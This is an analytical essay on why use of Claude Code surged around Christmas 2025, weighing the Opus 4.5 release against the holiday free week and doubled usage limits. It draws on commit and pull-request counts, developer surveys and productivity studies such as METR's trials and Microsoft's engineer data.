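With less than a month to go, the 20% forecast looks badly wrong for commits that credit Claude. The tracking project Amplifying counted 3.8 million of them in the week of 23 November (*State of the Coding Agent Market*, 2026). The aifoc.us figures imply that the total number of public commits grew from about 26 million a week in September 2025 to about 58 million by mid-March. Even if the total hadn't grown since March, Claude Code's share would be under 7%.

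The total number of commits on GitHub has probably grown a great deal. In April, Willison (2026) quoted Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, as saying that the site had 1 billion commits in 2025 and was now receiving 275 million a week. That is fourteen times the weekly average for 2025. Daigle's totals clearly don't cover the same commits as the aifoc.us ones, so combining them would give a meaningless percentage. But they show why Claude Code's share is hard to forecast. Its commits can grow quickly and still become a smaller share of the total if other agents, or people using them, add commits faster.

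The forecast would look much better if it had been about pull requests. Amplifying found that 17.5% of all public pull requests created on 30 November carried Claude's mark. The share was 20.7% in an early November sample reported in Amplifying's *Claude Code*. Amplifying counted 18,800 marked pull requests a week in December 2025 and 1.9 million a week in late November 2026. That is a hundredfold rise, while marked commits rose about tenfold over the same period. Some of the difference may come from people letting Claude Code open the pull request as well as write the code.

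EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives GitHub's own figures, in which agents of all kinds, not just Claude Code, started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. Amplifying found a public sign of an agent on only about 18% of the recent pull requests it sampled. The two measures differ in coverage and date, but the large gap suggests that outsiders miss much of what agents do.

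### Asking programmers what they use at work

Surveys can reach people who work on private code. JetBrains, a company that makes editors for programmers, surveyed more than 10,000 professional developers in January 2026 for *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026). It recruited most of them through Instagram advertisements that didn't mention AI, to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics, and weighted the answers to match the world's developers by region and experience. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a larger survey conducted between May and July.

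| Claude Code | April–June 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of it | 31% | 49% | 57% | not reported |
| Used it at work | about 3% | about 12% | 18% | 39% |
| Users per 100 who had heard of it | 10 | 24 | 32 | not reported |

The September figure for use is January's divided by 1.5, because JetBrains said use was one and a half times as high in January. The last row is the second row divided by the first.

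Use of Claude Code at work was already growing quickly before Opus 4.5 was released, and growth sped up after the holidays, not during them. The share of people using it at work rose about 9 percentage points in the roughly four months to September 2025. It rose only 6 points in the four months to January, which included the new model's release and the holidays, and then 21 points in the next five months.

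This is less surprising than it looks, because someone who took up Claude Code on 28 December might not have had permission to use it at work by the time JetBrains asked. The surveys also reached somewhat different people in different ways, so a difference of a point or two between waves means little, but the jump from 18% to 39% is far too large to dismiss on those grounds.

Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, surveyed its subscribers at the start of the year and got nearly a thousand responses. Its *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) reported that Claude Code "dominates tool usage". But among JetBrains' respondents that January, GitHub Copilot was still well ahead, with 29% using it at work.

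The two results are compatible because the newsletter surveyed a much narrower group. The Pragmatic Engineer asked readers to spend 10 to 15 minutes answering questions about AI tools and offered a detailed report in return. People who already cared about such tools had the most reason to accept. The survey is therefore good evidence about keen, well-informed engineers. Other engineers may follow their choices later, since Claude Code had overtaken Copilot in JetBrains' own survey by the summer.

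### Anthropic's figures and web traffic

On 12 February 2026, while announcing a $30 billion investment, Anthropic said that weekly users of Claude Code had doubled since 1 January, but didn't say how many there were. Marked commits rose at least two and a half times over roughly the same weeks, so the average user was probably also committing more.

The doubling is hard to interpret because it is measured from 1 January, when use may have been unusually low or high. Suppose a million people used Claude Code in a normal week of December, but 200,000 of them stayed away from their computers at New Year. If 1.6 million people used it in mid-February, Anthropic could correctly report a doubling from 800,000, although use had grown by only 60% since December. If the free week instead brought in many extra people, use would have more than doubled from its normal December level.

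Anthropic's business figures are less prone to this problem. Business subscriptions to Claude Code had quadrupled since the start of the year, and its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had more than doubled to over $2.5 billion, with more than half coming from businesses. Hobbyists on flat monthly plans pay the same however much they use it, so a surge in holiday projects among existing subscribers could have produced many social media posts without adding much revenue. Anthropic was speaking to investors and chose flattering measures, but holiday experimentation would be a poor explanation for these figures.

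Web traffic is a poorer guide. Olson cited an estimate from the market-research firm Similarweb that Claude's total web audience in December was more than double that of a year earlier, but most of that year passed before Opus 4.5 came out. Sensor Tower, another such firm, found that daily desktop visitors in the first half of January were up 12% on December, but some rise is normal when office workers return from the holidays. Both firms measured visits to Claude in general, which include many people who never program and may miss programmers who work only in the terminal.

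Download counts can also be a poor measure of use. Claude Code's weekly downloads from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, fell from about 13 million to 8 million in late April 2026. Amplifying attributes this to Anthropic recommending a different installer rather than to people leaving.

### The case for the model

Some reviewers were very impressed a month before the holidays. Every, the company run by Dan Shipper, published *Vibe Check* (2025) on the day Opus 4.5 was released and called it the best coding model its staff had used. The staff thought earlier models could build a simple first version of an app, but that the code became convoluted and contradictory if you kept adding to it. They hadn't found that limit with Opus 4.5. Kieran Klaassen, who runs Every's email assistant, worked on 11 projects in about six hours, and none of them went badly wrong.

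The company Every sells AI products, and its staff had tested the model for only a few days, too short a time to justify their remark that it seemed able to "vibe code forever". But Christmas can't explain their enthusiasm, because they had also used the rival models and were comparing them under the same conditions, in the same working week.

Willison tried the model at about the same time and wrote in his release-day review that he kept working at the same pace after going back to Sonnet 4.5. He thought this was partly because ordinary production work was a less effective way to evaluate a model than he had expected. He had also run out of tasks just beyond what the best models could do. He wanted AI companies to publish prompts that failed on the old model and worked on the new one, which he would find more informative than a gain of a few points on a benchmark.

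If he, an expert with both models at hand, couldn't feel the difference in two days, most programmers wouldn't have felt it in the first week either. By May he was saying that it "took a little while" to become clear that coding agents had got good in November, as quoted in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison* (sahilds1, 2026). The delay of about a month between the release and the excitement is therefore equally compatible with the model being the main cause and with it being a modest improvement that people noticed only when they had time to play with it.

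Growth after the holidays is the better evidence that the model drove use. Weekly commits kept doubling after people returned to work and usage limits returned to normal. If people had used Claude Code only for fun, commits would probably have fallen in January as they abandoned their party planners and browser games. Businesses also kept paying for it.

But Opus 4.5 can't account for all of this growth. Anthropic launched more than thirty products and features in January and released Opus 4.6 in early February. By the time JetBrains ran its summer survey, Opus 4.5 was an old model. On the day it released Opus 4.5 in November, Anthropic also cut the price, loosened the limits on Opus and improved plan mode. Someone who had avoided the previous Opus because it used up their allowance might have switched for the lower price and only then discovered that they liked the model.

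### Helen Toner and the free week

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that the model was better, but "it's not that it's a huge change". She thought the winter holiday was the real catalyst because it gave people extra hours to set up and experiment with Claude Code.

The free week is a plausible explanation because a tool like Claude Code takes a lot of time to learn before it saves any. Suppose a programmer needs ten hours to install it, learn its permissions and modes, and find out which jobs it does well, after which it saves two hours a week. Learning it is clearly worthwhile, since it saves ten hours within five weeks, but a programmer with a deadline on Friday still can't spare the time. If thousands of programmers are in that position, a free week can lead many of them to adopt the tool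 at once, even if it has been worth learning for months.

It also explains why continued growth in January doesn't refute Toner. People who learned Claude Code at Christmas had already put in the initial effort, and they could then use it at work and show colleagues. The rise in use at work after January and the fourfold rise in business subscriptions are what you would expect if that happened, but a better model would produce the same pattern.

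The free week should show up most strongly in public code, much of which seems to be written in people's spare time. Amplifying found that between May and August 2026, people opened only 10.5% fewer Claude Code pull requests on a weekend day than on a weekday. It read a similar dip across all agents as a sign that they are mostly workday tools, but a dip this small suggests the opposite. A tool that people used mainly at the office should produce almost no pull requests on Sundays, unless agents were running unattended. Public commits are therefore sensitive to holidays but a rather poor measure of use at work.

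Toner's argument can't by itself explain why this holiday had this effect, since programmers have time off every year. Claude Code first appeared in February 2025, so there is no earlier Christmas for comparison. The summer is only a partial substitute. Use at work quadrupled between the spring and September of 2025, a period that included some people's holidays, but there was no comparable public frenzy.

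### The doubled limits

Anthropic made the free week more productive by doubling the usage limits of individual subscribers. Anthropic set these terms:

- The offer ran from midnight at the start of 25 December to the end of 31 December, in Coordinated Universal Time.
- It covered the Pro plan and both versions of the Max plan, including people who signed up that week. It excluded Team and Enterprise plans.
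- Both the five-hour limit and the weekly limit doubled, with no extra charge.
- Anthropic reset everyone's weekly allowance when the offer began.
- The extra use applied to Claude Code, the Claude website and Claude in Chrome, a browser extension.

The reset made the offer more generous than doubled limits alone. A subscriber who used up a week's allowance on 24 December got a new one, twice the usual size, the next day instead of having to wait until the following week. Over the two periods, they could use three times a normal week's amount.

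The extra allowance probably affected how much people built more than how many people joined in. A beginner who stops after an hour doesn't need it, but it matters a lot to someone like Ubl, who was building software for ten hours a day. It may also have gotten people used to running several sessions at once, which would use up a normal Pro allowance quickly.

The higher limits can't directly explain the later growth, which continued after they returned to normal on 1 January. They may have contributed indirectly, since the week let people try heavier use, and some who hit the old limits in January may have moved to a more expensive plan. Anthropic could check this by counting upgrades among people who exceeded their normal allowance in the last week of December.

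### Posts seen by millions

Karpathy's and Dogan's posts each had millions of views, and more such posts followed. On 19 January Ryan Dahl, who created Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript outside a browser, wrote that "the era of humans writing code is over". His post had 7.25 million views by the time O'Laughlin and colleagues reproduced it. One person can account for several views, and many viewers were surely not programmers, but few developers who used X that month can have missed the subject.

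Publicity could have caused some of the growth even if every post was exaggerated. Someone who had tried an agent once and given up might try again after reading that a famous engineer had changed their mind. Colleagues matter too, since Microsoft found that peers' use predicted whether a developer would try such tools.

JetBrains' numbers suggest that greater awareness of Claude Code accounted for the smaller part of its growth. The proportion of developers who had heard of it rose by 8 points between September and January, less than half the rise over the previous few months. Use at work rose by six points to 18%, but would have reached only 14% if developers who had heard of the tool had been no more likely to use it than in September. About two of the six points therefore came from more people having heard of it, and the other four came from people being more likely to use it once they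 had.

Viral posts could still have persuaded many people who already knew the product. But the publicity was partly a result of the model and the holiday. Dogan had something to post because Claude Code had done well on a problem she understood, and Ubl had a week to build something worth announcing. Their posts brought in new users, some of whom posted as well. Treating publicity as a separate third cause would count part of the model's and the holiday's effects twice.

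### The comparison with Codex

Codex users had the same holiday and the same extra allowance, because OpenAI doubled its limits until 1 January. Geo News' *AI coding assistant Codex and Claude's usage limits increased amid Christmas holiday* describes Anthropic as copying the idea. Programmers also praised GPT-5.2, and Willison mentioned OpenAI's models alongside Opus 4.5 when he wrote of an inflection point. If free time, generous limits and a good new model were enough, Codex should have had a similar surge.

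We can't tell from commit counts whether Codex grew as much as Claude Code, because Codex's work mostly reaches a project through squashed pull requests, which erase the credit. Khosravani and Mockus found 843 commits by Codex in their own census, compared with 814,522 pull requests in another team's count. For Claude Code, the numbers were 850,157 commits and 5,137 pull requests. A chart of credited commits would show Claude Code rising sharply and Codex staying near zero, even if the two had grown equally.

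The JetBrains survey is fairer. In January, 3% of its respondents used Codex at work and 27% had heard of it, compared with 18% and 57% for Claude Code. JetBrains collected those answers before OpenAI released a desktop app for Codex. Another 28% of developers were using plain ChatGPT for programming. By the summer, 16% used Codex, about five times the January share. Claude Code's share roughly doubled, but it gained more users in total. Over the same period, Copilot fell from 29% to 21%, and Cursor, an editor built around AI, fell from 18% to 12%.

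Claude Code's big lead at Christmas was therefore at least partly due to a head start. About one developer in eight was already using it at work in September, so many people could recommend it, write guides and help beginners during the free week. Codex grew later, without a holiday boost, when it had newer models and an app that didn't require the terminal.

Figures for all agents suggest that use rose broadly, with Claude Code among the fastest-growing. Longport's *AI Agents Arrive, GitHub Is "Swamped"*, citing the technology publication The Information, reports that agents opened about 4 million pull requests in September 2025 and over 17 million in March 2026. Those pull requests grew about fourfold, while Claude Code's signed commits grew fourteenfold over about the same period. Pull requests and commits can grow at very different rates, so Claude Code's lead in growth may be smaller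 than these figures suggest.

### What the timing can separate, and what would settle the rest

The spread of Claude Code was well under way in the summer of 2025, before Opus 4.5 or the holidays. Some of the praise for Opus 4.5 came in November, so holiday boredom didn't start it. Use was still growing in February, when the doubled limits no longer applied, so they can't have driven that growth.

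The available evidence doesn't show how much of the faster growth after Christmas came from the model and how much from the free week, partly because the two probably multiplied each other's effects. For example, if 20,000 people try Claude Code in an ordinary month and 10% keep using it, it gains 2,000 regular users. If a free week raises the number who try it to 100,000 and a better model raises the share who stay to 30%, it gains 30,000. With the free week alone it would have gained 10,000, and with the better model alone, 6,000.

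| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Free week | 10,000 | 30,000 |

Together, the new model and the free week add 28,000 regular users. The model alone would have added 4,000 and the free week alone 8,000. The remaining 16,000 require both, so they can't be credited to either one alone. Toner could therefore be right that the holiday was the catalyst, and Willison could also be right that the models had crossed a capability threshold.

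The evidence fits this picture reasonably well. So many people probably tried Claude Code in the same fortnight because they had free time and had seen the publicity, and they probably stayed because the product was useful. The size of each effect is still a guess.

Anthropic could better estimate whether the model or the holiday drove adoption by using records it presumably has to group users by start date and count how many were still active eight weeks later. If users who started in early December stayed as often as those who started over Christmas, and both groups stayed more often than those who started in October, that would suggest the model mattered more. If the October group had stayed just as often, the holiday would look more important, because the main change would have been in how many people tried Claude Code.

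Weekly totals for the month before Christmas would also help, because the aifoc.us figures quoted above skip from late September to late December. They don't show whether growth sped up after 24 November or only after 25 December. Thanksgiving fell three days after the release, so Americans had a four-day weekend with the new model but without doubled limits. A jump in use that weekend would show that free time could raise use before the famous posts appeared.

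Another test is to compare countries with different holidays. In Japan, 25 December is an ordinary working day, and the long break comes at New Year. If Japanese use rose as sharply as American use in the last full week of December, free time was probably not the main reason. A rise in Japan a week later would make Toner's case much stronger. The doubled limits applied in both countries, so they wouldn't explain a difference in timing.

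The cleanest way to separate the model's effect from the free week's would have been for Anthropic to randomly assign half of its new Claude Code users to Opus 4.5 and half to Sonnet 4.5 over the holidays, with the same harness and allowance. Both groups would have had the free week and read the same posts, so any difference in how many were still using Claude Code in March would have come from the model.

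## Whether the gains held in ordinary work

When the holiday posts appeared, the best-known experiment on experienced programmers had found that AI slowed them down. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran it in the first half of 2025 with 16 developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

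The study's random assignment makes it stronger evidence than any holiday post, because the developers couldn't use AI only for the jobs that suited it. But it tested the tools of early 2025, whose models were at least six months old by the time Karpathy wrote that he felt behind.

### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR, 2026). Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up. METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

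The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

Leaving even one such task out of the trial can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with an agent and 20 by hand. AI cuts the total by 47%, from 38 hours to 20. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, METR will measure no gain. The best holiday projects resembled that tenth task, so a trial like this would tend to miss them.

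METR therefore thinks its estimates are likely lower bounds. It also found task times harder to trust, because developers who ran several agents at once couldn't easily say how long they had spent on each one.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people to judge the effect themselves. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had in mind its earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

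### Microsoft's engineers after the holidays

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) used records of tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, so no one had to give up AI for the study. Some of these engineers took up Claude Code or Copilot CLI, a similar agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. The main estimate is for engineers who used either tool between 5 and 11 January 2026, the first full working week after the holidays, and covers the period until 29 April.

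To estimate how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools, the researchers built a synthetic control. They randomly divided engineers who had never used either tool into ten groups and calculated how many pull requests each group merged per engineer per day. They then used a statistical model to find the combination of groups that most closely matched the adopters' rate over the 461 days before 5 January. They used the same combination to estimate the adopters' rate without the tools after that date.

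The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval: 14.5% to 33.7%). A post-holiday rebound can't explain this, since it would have raised the comparison groups' output too. The researchers also repeated the analysis with a false starting date of 6 October 2025 and found a change of about −1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. That check can't rule out a cause that affected only the adopters in January. For instance, some may have tried an agent because they were about to start a project that needed a lot of code.

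*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an earlier AI tool. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, the increase in commits and lines of code faded in the second month and was gone by the third. Anyone who knew of that study in December could reasonably have expected the excitement about Claude Code to fade too.

At Microsoft, the gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the intervals around the two estimates overlap so much that the drop could easily be chance. Four months is too short to reveal a slow decline.

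The engineers had also had AI in their editors for years, so the 24% gain came from adding a command-line agent. The gain over working with no AI could be larger. But people who start using a new tool in its first week are probably keener than later users.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more. The comparison probably overstates the tools' effect, because someone who spends a week in meetings won't open Claude Code and won't merge much either. The researchers treat the pattern as an association for much the same reason.

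### Claude Code against Copilot CLI

Among engineers who used only one of the tools, Claude Code users merged 11.4% more pull requests in weeks when they used it than in weeks when they didn't, and Copilot CLI users merged 24.9% more. The difference between the tools is far too large to be chance, and it contradicts both the holiday posts and most of the developer surveys.

The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot CLI and buys Claude Code, and acknowledge that this may have influenced their work. They suggest that engineers used the tools for different jobs, or that Microsoft had adapted Copilot CLI better to how its engineers work. They counted pull requests only in Azure DevOps, one of the systems where Microsoft keeps its code. If Claude Code's users did more of their work elsewhere, this count would understate their gain.

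GitHub Copilot can run Claude models too, and the researchers used it, mostly with Claude Opus, to draft the paper and write the analysis code. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence about harnesses at one company, Microsoft, rather than a test of Opus against a rival model. The results there count against the idea that Claude Code's harness was far ahead. A longer comparison at Microsoft is unlikely, because shortly after the study period the company announced that most of its engineers would lose their Claude Code licences.

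The study also helps explain how such tools spread, though only for Copilot CLI. When more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager had used it in the previous two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as when none had. If the engineer's direct manager used it, the odds were 82% higher. Colleagues may have persuaded each other, or engineers who like new tools may work on the same teams. Engineers who had often used Copilot in their editors were more likely to try Copilot CLI but less likely to keep using it.

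### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

A count of merged pull requests rewards people for making many small changes, and it doesn't show whether the changes were worth making. This problem is worst when the count is also a target. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

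The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't raising the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Larger changes don't prove that developers did more useful work, though, since agents sometimes write far more code than a job needs.

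A developer's output rose by about 12% on starting to use AI, then grew gradually until it had roughly doubled after nine months. The more cautious main estimate by He and colleagues removes changes common to the whole company and puts the gain at about 1.5 times at the level of use in April 2026. Someone who judged Claude Code after one week might therefore have seen only a small part of the eventual benefit, which fits Karpathy's suspicion that he was getting too little from his tools. But the models improved over the same months, and productive developers may use AI more because they have more to do.

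By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, and the share rose fastest after the release of Opus 4.5. This makes Orosz's 90% and Karpathy's 80% believable for professional work, at least at a company that tried hard to reach such a share. But these percentages are a poor measure of productivity, since output per developer only doubled as AI's share of the code rose from almost none to nearly all.

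He and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of Opus 4.5. When they tested their method on an invented model release dated August 2025, it estimated an effect as large as those of the real releases, because AI use was rising throughout the period.

The findings support the sceptics' complaint about greenfield projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern languages, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

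The company set no limit on what its developers could spend. Claude Code's cost per developer rose from $42 a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. He and his colleagues consider the company close to a best case and suggest treating its gains as an upper bound.

### Who checks all this code

After the order to double output, the company's developers opened three times as many pull requests as before. The number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by letting AI do more of the reviewing.

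| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Code quality didn't collapse as a result. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can reveal a change that breaks something right away, but they would probably miss the payment bug in Karpathy's MenuGen, which affected only some customers. Developers have to notice a fault before they can undo or fix it, and that may take longer when fewer people read the code.

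*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites less favorable May 2026 figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Across 22,000 developers, the individual gains from AI had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains.

The incident figure is the most worrying of the three. A developer who writes twice as much code of the same quality will produce twice as many bugs, but the number of incidents per pull request should stay the same. If it rose, changes had become either riskier or bigger on average. Faros has a commercial interest in persuading companies to monitor such things, and a large percentage increase can start from a very low base. Still, incidents matter more to users than reverts do.

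Research on how hard the code is to maintain is also mixed. He and colleagues cite one study in which agent-written code needed rewriting more often, and a controlled experiment in which programmers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. Neither they nor the Microsoft researchers counted security flaws, so these studies can't show how often flaws like the dangerous link on the learning site's profile page occur.

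### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked beyond pull requests to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched those who adopted AI tools with developers who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. For people who took up Claude Code in 2025, they found these changes 21 to 30 weeks later:

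| Weekly output | Average increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 981% |
| Files changed | 288% |
| Commits | 199% |
| Pull requests | 146% |
| Repositories worked on | 49% |
| Releases | 29% |

Developers who adopted Claude Code were changing almost eleven times as many lines of code as before but releasing only 1.3 times as many versions of their software. The release figure is less certain because it excludes the majority of developers, who had published no releases beforehand.

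The increase in pull requests is six times Microsoft's 24%, partly because Demirer and colleagues average each developer's percentage change. A hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two therefore raises the average as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 100. Across the agents they studied, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active.

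People also tend to adopt tools when they are about to get busy. Developers who started using Docker, which packages software to run the same way on any computer, made 23% more commits in the long run, even though Docker contains no AI. Some of Claude Code's apparent gain probably comes from this timing, though nowhere near all of it.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate how easily extra AI output can replace that work, a quantity economists call the elasticity of substitution, and arrive at 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version of their model with a single stage, where *C* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort and the two have equal weight, output is:

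(½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The gain is larger under Amdahl's law because people can spend the time they save on the rest of the job.

This study also offers evidence on whether the model or the free week drove the surge. Demirer and colleagues separately examined developers who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their extra commits declined and then levelled off under the two earlier Opus models, then rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. Helen Toner's explanation, that people needed the holiday to install Claude Code and learn the basics, doesn't fit these developers because they had already been using it for months. The comparison with the same weeks of 2024 accounts for the effect of a normal Christmas, but not for the doubled limits or the unusual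 excitement of Christmas 2025. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that the new model changed how much experienced users produced.

### Working in unfamiliar languages

Several people who built software over the holidays used languages they barely knew, as Woolf did with Rust. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) measured how common this was among 5,346 GitHub developers who began using Claude Code between April 2025 and January 2026. More than half had started by the end of September, before Opus 4.5 and the holidays. Both researchers have ties to GitHub.

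In the month a developer adopted Claude Code, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. The average is below one because many developers had months with no public work. The increase shrank to 1.2 languages a month later and 0.7 the month after that. About half of the initial increase came from languages the developer hadn't used earlier in the study.

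Some of the rise is true almost by definition, because Quispe and Xu date adoption by a developer's first commit that credits Claude, and that commit usually contains code in some language. When they excluded all commits that credited Claude, the rise in the first month was still 1.7 languages. Developers may have been fixing and extending the agent's code themselves, although some of the remaining commits could be Claude's work with the credit line removed.

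Even so, the study doesn't prove that Claude Code caused the change. A developer who decides to write an app in Rust might install Claude Code because they don't know Rust. The new language and the new tool would appear in the same month, but the decision to build the app would have caused both. Quispe and Xu say their method can't rule this out. They also don't claim that developers learned the new languages, only that developers produced working code in them.

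The direction of causation may not matter much for someone like Woolf. If he would have given up on the Rust project without an agent, Claude Code made it possible, even though the idea came first. The study can't show how many of these projects would have gone ahead anyway.

### Whether newer models increased the gains

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tested the effect of a better model by studying developers who lost access to one. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, a US export-control order cut off everyone's access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a hard coding benchmark. Hua compared 297 of them with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5.

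Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also studied developers who switched to new Claude models during 2026. Their merge rate didn't rise, and they merged only 2.4% more pull requests a week than people who hadn't switched, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%.

The merge rate is a poor test of a model. Developers who switched were already getting about 95% of their pull requests merged, which left almost no room for improvement. In a sample from the Fable 5 comparison, authors had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, so a merge mostly meant that the author was satisfied. The weekly count could still rise, but its interval is too wide to rule out a useful gain.

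Hua suspects that people mostly gave the agents jobs the older model could already do. That fits the earlier arithmetic about thresholds, since a better model changes little once everyday jobs nearly always succeed. Hua's comparisons begin in February 2026, so they don't test the switch from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

### How 24% and 27 to 1 can both be right

Ubl's week works out to about 27 hours of manual work replaced for each hour he spent, while Microsoft's engineers merged 24% more pull requests. Ubl's figure covers the time needed to build one project he had chosen, whereas Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted everything an employee merged over four months, including work on old code and in weeks full of meetings.

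Suppose an engineer spends a fifth of the week on jobs that suit an agent as well as Ubl's did, and does them 27 times faster, with no gain on other work. By Amdahl's law, total output rises by 24% if the engineer spreads the saved time over the same mix of work. The one-fifth is an assumption chosen to match the Microsoft result, but the example shows that a very large gain on some tasks can produce a modest average gain.

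The Microsoft average is therefore almost useless for checking Ubl's figure. The same engineer's output would rise by 20% with the lowest plausible ratio for his week, 5.5 to 1, and by 24% with the highest, 55 to 1.

The two comparisons also have different baselines. Ubl imagined working without AI, while Microsoft's engineers already had it in their editors. The 24% is also an average that includes people who gained nothing, whereas Ubl's account was one of the most impressive stories of the holidays.

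Demirer and colleagues found nearly the same gap within a single group of developers. The amount of code they wrote rose elevenfold, but their releases rose by less than a third, so a developer posting about code output would report a much larger gain than a manager counting releases.

### Other holiday claims

The studies support Hansson's claim that agents could do professional work on existing software, and they count against the suspicion that people would lose interest once the novelty wore off. They don't support expecting the largest reported gains across a whole company. Shipper said that one engineer could do the work of four or five, and Duca stopped hiring because he felt five times as productive. But the company that set out to double its output needed ten months, unlimited AI spending and a new way of reviewing code to do it.

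Cherny's 259 pull requests in thirty days were almost six times what the average developer at that company managed in April 2026, when AI was already writing most of its code. His pull requests may have been smaller or easier to approve, but the comparison suggests few people should have expected to match him.

None of the studies tested Dogan's most interesting claim, that Claude Code came up with a good design without being told the design. Pull request counts don't measure design quality. Researchers could test her claim by giving agents design problems that expert teams have already worked through and asking other experts to judge the proposals without knowing who wrote them.

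The studies also followed people who already wrote software, so they can't show what happened to the beginners in Olson's report. The closest evidence comes from app stores, where Demirer and colleagues found more new apps from mid-2025 onwards but no increase in total use of new apps. A growing share failed to attract even a modest audience. That would discourage someone hoping to start a business, but Ashworth built his lighting app for three people, and it would count as a failure by the same measure.
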